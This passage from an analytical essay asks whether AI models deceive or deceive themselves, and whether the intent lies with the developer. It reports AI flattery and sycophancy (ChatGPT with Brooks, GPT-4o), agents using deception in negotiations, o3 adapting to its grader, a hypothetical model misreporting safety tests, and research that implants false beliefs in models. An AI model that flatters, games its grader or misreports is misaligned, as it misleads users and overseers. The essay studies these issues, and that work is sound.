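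The college had two safeguards. Its staff phoned each applicant without the agent present, and they withdrew students who never took part and couldn't be reached before those students incurred a debt. In September 2015, with enrolments falling and agents complaining, the college abolished both. Its monthly income from the scheme rose from $326,125 in August to about $18.9 million in December. Among students who stayed enrolled long enough to incur the debt, the share who completed no units rose from 81.9% to 98.9%.

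The college argued that it had not intended agents to misbehave or unsuitable students to enrol, but the High Court of Australia dismissed its appeal. Justice Gordon cited Bant, wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems", and inferred from the design of the college's system that the college had intended to profit at students' expense. Justice Edelman accepted that the college didn't want unsuitable students for their own sake, but held that it had chosen them as a means to profit. He added that the regulator did not have to show that any individual had made this choice.

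His reasoning closely follows the distinction between a means and a side effect. Before the change, about half of the students left without owing anything, many because the college withdrew them. Much of the extra money came from students whom the safeguards would have removed, so their enrolment was part of how the college's plan worked, whereas the children's deaths played no part in how Strategic Bomber's plan worked.

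It is less clear how far the court adopted Bant's model. In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, Bant (2024) wrote that the High Court had found that corporations think and act through their systems. Her 2025 article is more cautious. It describes the endorsement as partial, with Justices Gordon and Edelman endorsing the model separately and two more of the seven judges arguably supporting Gordon's analysis. Edelman would attribute a system's actions to a company if senior people authorised the system. Bant disagrees because she thinks this would let a company plead ignorance of a practice that its own training and bonus schemes encouraged, if its senior officers hadn't noticed the problem.

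The case is also an easy test of the model, because many people at the college knew what was going on. An audit of a partner campus without the safeguards had found that about 85% of the students who fell into debt never opened the learning system. Senior staff discussed the audit, and a manager wrote to the chief executive in August 2015 urging him to keep the checks. A court might have reached the same result by looking for a guilty executive. The case does not show how the judges would have treated a company in which no one had noticed the problem.

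The tutoring company could be such a case. A judge applying Bant's model would see that the company trained the tutor on students' ratings, never checked whether the praise was deserved, and repeated the training every term. On Edelman's reasoning, the company would have intended students' false beliefs as a means if the extra income depended on them. What a company does after a failure also matters under Bant's model. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update would count in its favour, but its choice to keep an earlier sycophantic version would count against it.

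Inferring intention from the system may not distinguish a deceptive company from a careless one. A company that designed its tutor to mislead students might run exactly the same training as one that never considered whether its tutor would mislead them. If neither can prove a mistake, a court could find the same intention in both. That may be a fair way to treat companies that profit from not checking, but it doesn't show that the careless company planned to mislead anyone.

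### Rules that work without intention

Under consumer law, a court usually does not need to find that a company intended to mislead. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out the test Florida's courts use. A deceptive act is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The US Federal Trade Commission has applied much the same test nationally since 1983. Neither test requires intention, so both come close to Judith Simon's proposal that deception should not have to be intentional.

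The student could fit this test quite well. She asked a product sold for assessing essays whether hers was good, reasonably believed the answer, and handed in weak work. A court would not have to find out what anybody at the company wanted. Florida can also seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation. Under the statute, a company acts wilfully if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness can be enough.

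The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

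The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but "or the effect" means that a regulator needn't prove that the provider wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. A finding based only on a system's effects would therefore not establish its maker's objective. According to the Act's recitals, the provider need not have intended the harm either. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. This makes reward pressure relevant to the ban, though undeserved praise for a school essay would rarely do enough harm to breach it.

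By contrast, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims" to incite or encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Its ban on discrimination also requires intent, which a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove. If a chatbot learned to agree with everything its users said, and so encouraged one of them to hurt himself, Texas could not win under the self-harm provision by showing only what the chatbot had written. It would also have to show that the developer or deployer had aimed at encouragement of that kind.

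The Texas Act has no general ban on deception, so the state would have to use its ordinary consumer-protection law against a flattering tutor. The Act gives a defence to developers who discover a violation through their own testing, so they have less reason to avoid looking for violations.

### The lawsuits over sycophancy

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT are the closest parallel in the current litigation to the tutor's false praise. According to the Florida Attorney General, Brooks had never completed high school when he began discussing mathematics with the chatbot. Over several weeks, it told him that he had discovered a revolutionary theory and broken modern cryptography. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said it wasn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered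 him in 91%.

Brooks sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, in one of seven suits filed together. The suits allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking, said it was reviewing the filings, and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

According to Florida, ChatGPT also told Brooks that he would need a paid subscription to fully work out his theory, and he bought one immediately. If a human salesman had said this while knowing the theory was nonsense, he would have been using Brooks's false belief to make a sale. The exchange shows that OpenAI profited from the belief, but not that anyone there had planned to sell subscriptions this way. The logs also don't show whether the model internally represented the theory as worthless while praising it.

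Florida filed its own suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI built it to draw users into ever deeper conversations, "regardless of truth or safety", because those conversations bring in training data and subscriptions. The complaint describes the company's state of mind most harshly in a passage about teenagers, as reckless at best and wilful at worst. That description applies to the design of ChatGPT to act like a friend, and flattery is only part of that design.

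If Florida could prove the alleged purpose, it would have much of what it needs to show that the developer supplied the intention. Its evidence so far is indirect and consists of OpenAI's financial interest in long conversations, disturbing chat logs, and a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio could result from a plan to please people, but it could also result from training that rewarded agreement without any such plan, and some of the users were presumably right. OpenAI describes the flattery in its GPT-4o update as a fault that its tests failed to catch. Florida also alleges that Altman personally chose which features went into production, which would help a court looking for a senior individual, but he could have approved a feature without wanting users to believe anything false.

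Most of the misrepresentations Florida alleges are statements about the product. The state says OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, properly tested and capable of complex tasks. Its fraud claim rests on OpenAI's marketing, including the slogan that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". People at OpenAI wrote and published those words, so a court can ask what those people knew without deciding whether a model's output counts as the company's own statement.

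One item on the list concerns ChatGPT's own output. Florida says that the defendants falsely represent the chatbot as having human characteristics through its use of "I" and its emotional language. It thus treats the model's words as the company's, as the proxy view does, but doesn't argue for doing so. The false belief at issue is about what ChatGPT is, not about Brooks's theory. Florida describes the flattery in the factual background and uses it to support the claims that OpenAI's design was unfair and addictive. Florida could therefore win on every listed misrepresentation without a ruling that OpenAI had told Brooks his theory was true.

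Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate suits on 14 October 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that at least eight states are suing and describes a similar mixture of claims. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing while undermining safety for profit, that the harms were foreseeable, and that its chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans," said Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird.

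According to the full title of the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the alleged deception was about the safety of ChatGPT, so the claim concerns how the company described its product. OpenAI replied to the October suits that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, though the states doubt that the current product is less dangerous. None of these suits had gone to trial by early December 2026.

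### Intent as a tool

The most relevant ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of a fourteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued the maker of the chatbot he had become attached to. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression. In 2025 a federal court in Florida rejected that argument at an early stage and focused on how the company had designed the chatbot and whether it should have foreseen that users would become dependent. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the company had known or wanted.

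*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, May 2026) argues that the case shows courts can deal with purposeful-looking software without asking whether it has a mind. Gervais and Nay argue that judges use legal intent to decide which promises bind people, whom to blame, and which risks deserve stricter rules, not simply to report what went on in someone's head. A contract can bind a seller who privately thought he was joking, if his words and conduct gave the buyer good reason to take him seriously. The law has also never required intent to be "original" in the philosophers' sense, since a company's intent always derives from another source.

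They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example because children use it

People and companies would still be responsible. A firm that gives an AI agent a broad instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" takes the risk of how the agent carries it out, much as an employer does with a salesman.

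Gervais and Nay also ran experiments on the second factor. They asked an AI agent to build a web server and sabotaged the work with missing files, blocked permissions and similar faults. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In a separate experiment, agents negotiating a software licence used deception to get better terms. Gervais and Nay argue that people who deploy such agents will find it harder to plead ignorance as this kind of evidence accumulates, but they don't conclude that the agents had guilty minds. For the developer answer, the results are therefore better evidence that developers foresee deception than that they aim for it.

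Their account of design is more debatable. If a developer programs a chatbot to maximise the time users spend on it, and the chatbot does this by exploiting emotional weaknesses, Gervais and Nay call the harm "the successful execution of the design goal". But the goal was time spent, and the exploitation emerged in training as a means to it, which the developer may not have chosen or known about. A court may have good reasons to hold the developer responsible as if it had chosen that means. Gervais and Nay would accept this description, because they say their factors do not establish intent "metaphysically" but only justify attributing it for a particular legal purpose. The same conduct could count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

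Some legal definitions of intent are also broader than the philosophical one. Gervais and Nay cite *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a five-year-old boy moved a chair as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The court held that he could be liable for an intentional wrong if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit there, even if he did not mean to hurt her. By this standard, Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children in the school next door. A tutoring company that knew its training was substantially certain to leave some students with false beliefs might also intend those beliefs, although on Bratman's account it only foresees them.

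If a jury found that the company had acted intentionally, the student would still need to know which definition of intention the judge had given them. A verdict based on substantial certainty would show that the company foresaw the false beliefs, while one under consumer law might show only that the praise was likely to mislead her. A fraud verdict over the company's advertising would normally reveal more about somebody's state of mind, but that person would have lied about the product, not her essay. Losing her case would not prove that nobody meant to mislead her, because she has the burden of proof and may lack evidence.

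Documents disclosed in a lawsuit could be better evidence of a company's intention than the verdict. Suppose they included an email in which a manager rejected a more honest AI tutor because students who learned the truth about their essays would cancel their subscriptions. That email would be strong evidence that he intended students to stay misled, even if the judge dismissed the case on a technicality.

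## If the developer intends the misrepresentation, can the model still deceive itself?

Suppose an email proved that the tutoring company wanted students with weak essays to stay misled. Someone could still describe the tutor as deceiving itself, but Premise 6 rules this out. Under that premise, the model is not deceiving itself if the deceiver is distinct from it.

### Who ends up with the false belief?

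Anyone who intends to mislead must intend to mislead somebody, but premise 6 leaves out who that is. Users, the model or the developer's own staff could end up with the false belief, and different parties could have intended it.

| Who intended the false belief | Users hold it | The model holds it | The developer holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer deceives users through the model | The developer deceives the model | The developer deceives itself |
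| The model | The model deceives users | The model deceives itself | The model deceives the developer |
| Nobody | Users have a false belief, but nobody deceived them on the traditional definition | A mistake, or self-deception on the deflationary account | A mistake, or self-deception on the deflationary account |

If the developer supplies the intention, the company deceives students and the tutor is only its instrument. The tutor can be used to deceive without holding a false belief, just as a forged letter can.

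The developer's staff can be victims too. Suppose the company pays teachers to rate the tutor's comments and gives them two minutes per essay. The tutor learns to quote the marking criteria so fluently that the teachers approve undeserved praise. If a manager set the time limit to make this happen, he deceived his own raters and, through them, the students. But if he and everyone else in charge trusted the ratings, the developer answer identifies as deceivers people who were themselves mistaken about the tutor.

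### Teaching a model something false

Researchers have also tried to give models false beliefs on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, believe 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible reports of recent events, while others, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic science.

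They compared three methods. The first stated the falsehood in the model's instructions as persuasively as possible. The second edited the numbers inside the model that store a fact. The third continued the model's training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested how deeply the models held a claim by asking about it and by giving them tasks that relied on it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers also told models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense, and had a second model argue with them for four turns. Editing worked poorly in all these tests. The instructed model used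 the false claims in its tasks but often dropped them under pressure. The model trained on documents usually kept them and argued back, although its hold on the most blatant falsehoods was fragile.

A standard truth probe separated the two methods less clearly. After either instructions or document training, it mostly classed the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. So a probe can class a claim as true even when the model will abandon it in an argument. In a harder test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues looked for any consistent internal difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for the most plausible ones. They caution that such a difference doesn't prove disbelief, since it may only reflect quirks of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages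 do.

If the model believed that cakes bake at 450°F, the researchers arguably deceived it, since they knew the claim was false and meant the model to accept it. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, adds a condition that makes this less certain. A deceiver gives the victim fake or insufficient evidence, whereas someone who directly alters a victim's brain bypasses her agency. Editing a model's numbers resembles altering a brain. Training it on invented documents is more like giving it forged evidence, and the documents worked less well when they contradicted what the model had already learned, as lies usually do with people. But training adjusts a model to predict each document whether or not the model would have found it convincing, while a person reading a forged textbook can still doubt it.

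Either way, the model did not deceive itself about cakes, because it had no apparent wish for cakes to bake at 450°F and no apparent intention to convince itself that they did. Premise 6 leads to the same conclusion but for the wrong reason, since the researchers' intentions have nothing to do with it.

### Whose intention?

Intentionalists require the intention to be the self-deceiver's own. *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) has an example that shows why someone else's intention can't take its place. Ike, a forgetful prankster, secretly writes false entries in his friends' diaries. He then does the same in his own diary, forgets, and believes what he wrote, like the official who forged evidence of his own innocence. When Ike writes in a friend's diary, he deceives the friend, and she doesn't deceive herself by believing what she reads. Likewise, the researchers who trained a model on invented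 documents were deceiving the model, so their intention doesn't make it self-deceived.

A model could be in Ike's position only if it intentionally planted false documents in its own training data and the later version that believed them was still the same agent. Even then, some philosophers would not call this self-deception. Robert Audi, in a commentary printed with Mele's article, says Ike has merely caused his own deception, because he ends up believing the entry as wholeheartedly as anyone with an ordinary false belief.

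Donald Davidson and David Pears divide the mind so that one part can mislead another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pears treats the deceiving part as a separate centre of agency. That doesn't mean the deceiver could be outside the person altogether, because a part of someone's mind has access to what she knows and is trying to get something she wants. The tutoring company meets neither condition, since it has never seen the essay and wants subscriptions for itself.

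For Davidson, self-deception requires only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. In one example, a Nazi official recognises that his actions involve him in serious evil, and this moves him to convince himself that they don't. For the tutor to deceive itself in this way, its representation of the essay as weak would have to lead it to intend to convince itself that the essay was strong. Nothing in its training on ratings suggests such an intention.

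In another commentary on Mele's article, José Luis Bermúdez argues that self-deception requires less than this, because a self-deceiver may intend only to make herself believe something, whether or not it is true. She can even keep a contrary belief, provided that her reasoning doesn't bring the two together. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained behaved rather like this. It used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This suggests that a trained model can contain conflicting belief-like states that don't interact. But the researchers' training produced the conflict, and the model had no evident intention to acquire the false belief.

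None of these philosophers can therefore use the developer's intention to show that the model deceives itself. But premise 6 makes the stronger claim that a separate deceiver rules out self-deception, and intentionalists have no reason to accept it. Suppose a man hides an affair with forged hotel receipts. His wife suspects him, decides that she would rather trust him, and throws away a letter that would settle the matter. Both intend her to believe that he is faithful, so he deceives her while she also deceives herself. For an intentionalist, premise 6 is true only if the model has no intention of its own to deceive itself, and the developer's intention to deceive doesn't show that the model lacks one.

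### Believing the praise

Premise 6 is even less plausible on the deflationary account, on which self-deception requires only a belief biased by the believer's own motivation. Suppose Allison, who wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties, is told that the girl is doing well by the head of a private school who wants to keep the fees. If Allison also has a file of failed tests and explains them away as the work of unfair examiners, she is still deceiving herself, even though the head is deceiving her too.

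According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other people's support can't be the sole or primary cause of a self-deceptive belief, because then those people would have deceived the believer. If the head had forged the test results so well that any parent would have believed them, Allison would be his victim rather than self-deceived. A useful test is whether an impartial person with the same evidence would have believed the same thing.

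So a deflationist should reject premise 6, but rejecting it does not show that the tutor is self-deceived. Mele's first condition is that the person acquires a false belief. The tutor's internal state still represents the essay as weak, and nothing in the example gives it the belief that the essay is excellent. If training had changed its assessment to "strong", it might meet the condition, but its praise would then match its assessment and would no longer be a misrepresentation. A model can be self-deceived in Mele's sense and misrepresent the same matter only if a conflicting representation survives alongside the false belief, as may have happened in the gravity case.

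Even if the model had a false belief, it would not be deceiving itself unless a motive had biased that belief. Mele describes an experiment by Ziva Kunda that suggests how researchers might look for such a motive. Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article that said caffeine endangered women by contributing to breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but the men, whom the article didn't threaten, showed no such pattern. When the reported dangers were modest, the difference among the women disappeared. Everyone had the same evidence, so the women's wish to be healthy probably affected how they judged it.

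Researchers could show the tutor the same essay twice, once as the work of the student who will rate the reply and once as a stranger's essay with nobody waiting for feedback, and use a probe to compare its internal assessments. If only the reply became kinder when a rating was at stake, the tutor would be flattering the student while still representing the truth. If the internal assessment also rose, something like a motive might be distorting the tutor's judgement. Researchers would have to fit the probe on both settings to avoid the mistake that Jayabahu found in probes fitted only on honest answers. They would also have to rule out what psychologists call cold bias, which involves no motive. For example, the tutor might rate a student's own essay higher because essays introduced that way in its training data really were better.

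### Knowing the truth and saying otherwise

Some philosophers think self-deceivers don't believe the welcome falsehood. Audi thinks the self-deceiver knows the truth at some level but sincerely says the opposite. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher tries to discuss them, and feels dread when an email about her performance arrives. Her behaviour suggests she knows she is failing.

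The tutor's case is closest to this kind of self-deception, since its internal state is also accurate and its statement inaccurate, but the resemblance is not very close. Kent Bach, who also commented on Mele's article, describes self-deception as a repeated effort to avoid thinking something that keeps threatening to come to mind. Ellen fits this description because she has to keep ignoring emails. The tutor reads the whole essay, represents it as weak and praises it, with no sign that it is avoiding anything.

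It's also unclear what would make the tutor's praise sincere. One proposal is that self-deceivers are wrong about their own minds. On this view, Ellen mistakenly believes that she believes she is doing well, which lets her say so sincerely. To be like her, the tutor would need an inaccurate representation of its own assessment. The late version of o3 wrote that it planned to deceive. If those words reflected how it represented its plan, it was right about what it was doing and was not self-deceived, whatever its developer intended.

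Critics of Audi's view reply that people who know the truth and only say otherwise hardly seem deceived, and may just be avoiding an unpleasant thought. That objection seems even stronger for a chatbot. Ellen at least half convinces herself, and so loses the chance to improve her grade. If the tutor keeps using its accurate assessment elsewhere, for example to give the student easier exercises, it is hard to say what it has fooled itself about.

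The tests that Slocum and colleagues used could help show whether the tutor believed its praise. Researchers could tell the tutor that its training had rewarded flattery and ask it to judge the essay again using the marking criteria. If it promptly called the essay weak, there would be little reason to think it had ever believed the praise. If it defended the praise for four turns and recommended the student for an advanced class, training would probably have changed what it represents.

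### Borrowed motives

Hypnosis is a human case in which someone else supplies the idea but the subject carries it out. Dienes, Lush and colleagues (2016), in *Hypnosis as self-deception; meditation as self-insight*, argue that hypnosis is effectively a form of self-deception, because the experience depends on the subject being unaware of her own intentions. According to cold control theory, which *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* summarises, a person told that a mosquito is buzzing may intentionally imagine one while making herself believe that she isn't doing so deliberately, so that the buzzing seems to happen to her.

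If that theory is right, the hypnotist's intention doesn't replace the subject's. His request that she imagine something leads her to deceive herself about what she is doing. Kirsch (1997), in *Hypnotic responding and self-deception*, says that one leading theory of hypnosis fits a strict definition of self-deception, on which the subject holds two contradictory beliefs, while another fits Mele's looser definition. He reports evidence that many hypnotised people hold conflicting beliefs, while others convince themselves without keeping a contrary belief, and neither result supports premise 6.

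Indoctrination leads to self-deception in some cases but not others. Suppose a sect brings up a girl to believe that its founder never lied, and hides from her every record of his frauds. She is wrong about him but hasn't deceived herself, because she has no contrary evidence to mishandle. The sect teaches her brother to want the founder to be honest. As an adult he reads the court records, decides that they must be forgeries, and avoids anyone who might tell him otherwise. The sect gave him the wish, but he explained away the evidence himself, so by Mele's conditions he is self-deceived.

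The wish can be the brother's own even if someone else instilled it. People get many of their wishes from parents and teachers, and they would have few of their own if instilled wishes didn't count. Nor does he have to approve of the wish on reflection, because self-deceivers often fail to notice the wishes that bias them. Audi goes further and holds that self-deception doesn't depend on history at all, so a perfect replica of a self-deceived person would be self-deceived from the moment of its creation. How the wish works now is a better test than where it came from or whether he approves of it. It is his own if it guides how he handles evidence when no one from the sect is watching, and if he finds new excuses when new records appear.

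By this standard, a trained disposition could be the model's own even though a developer put it there. But a disposition need not be a motive. The tutor may have a fixed habit of turning low assessments into praise, which needn't involve wanting anything. The late version of o3 changed its behavior based on what it had learned about its grader's preferences, which looks more like a motive. For this to count as self-deception on Mele's account, the motive would have to bias the model's beliefs, not only its behavior.

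People also get help deceiving themselves. Wehofsits imagines a despotic boss who lets his employees know that he wants to hear how brilliant he is. They pretend to agree, which helps him go on believing it. The tutor could help a student in a similar way. If she has a folder of low marks from her teacher, she might turn to the tutor because it is kinder, and then tell herself that the teacher is biased. The company could be deceiving her while she deceives herself, and in this case the tutor would have neither a false belief nor a wish to create one.

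### The lab and its model as one agent

Laboratories also risk ending up in the boss's position, because they increasingly use models to check their own work. Suppose a lab asks its model to review the safety tests for its next product. The model internally represents the product as unsafe but reports that it is safe, because training has taught it that reviewers like good news. The lab's executives believe the report. If the lab and the model are a single agent, that agent has information that the product is unsafe but believes it is safe, which begins to look like self-deception.

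Applied to the lab, Mele's conditions would be these:

1. The lab's belief that the product is safe is false.
2. The lab possesses evidence that, taken as a whole, counts against the belief.
3. The lab wants the product to be safe, or wants to release it, and this biases how it treats the evidence.
4. That biased treatment causes the belief.

The second condition is a problem if the only contrary evidence is inside the model. An unread internal state probably doesn't count as the lab's knowledge, so the lab's own instrument would have misled it. But if the lab had also recorded worrying probe readings or complaints from testers, it would have the evidence whether or not the model counted as part of the lab. Treating the lab and the model as one agent therefore matters less than it first appears.

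The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible precedent at NASA. Robert Trivers argues that the agency had strong incentives to see little risk in the O-rings, the rubber seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets. Its safety unit mishandled data showing that the seals were unsafe at certain temperatures, and this eventually led to the Challenger disaster. Some people at NASA knew about the danger, but their warnings stayed in parts of the organisation that its leaders didn't hear from. Trivers compares those leaders to the conscious part of a mind.

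The thesis *Institutional self-deception* argues that an institution can be self-deceived without any of its members being so. It rejects the sceptical view that only people deceive themselves, and that "NASA deceived itself" means that some of its managers did. A lab's procedures could produce such a case. Suppose its rules require three further checks of every alarming result but accept a reassuring one after a single check. The rules developed because alarming results delay releases. Each employee follows them in good faith, but the lab still ends up believing whatever suits it. In their commentary on Mele's article, Roy Baumeister and Karen Leith similarly argue that each step in an individual self-deceiver's reasoning can be plausible, so the bias shows only in the overall pattern.

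The third condition is hard to prove. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. It may have believed what it wanted to believe, or it may just have trusted numbers more than testers' impressions. To prove the first, someone would have to show that the company treated welcome results differently from unwelcome results of the same quality. An intentionalist would require more, such as a decision to keep worrying results from the safety board so that the company could go on believing its product was safe.

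If a lab really were self-deceived about its product, this would count against the developer answer. Wehofsits argues that someone who has fully convinced herself of something doesn't deceive others when she repeats it, because she no longer doubts it. She may still be responsible for misleading them, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. The same would apply to a lab that had talked itself into believing its product was safe and then reassured customers. But an executive who doubted the model's report and quoted it anyway would have deceived customers if the report was false and he meant them to believe it, however sincere his colleagues were.
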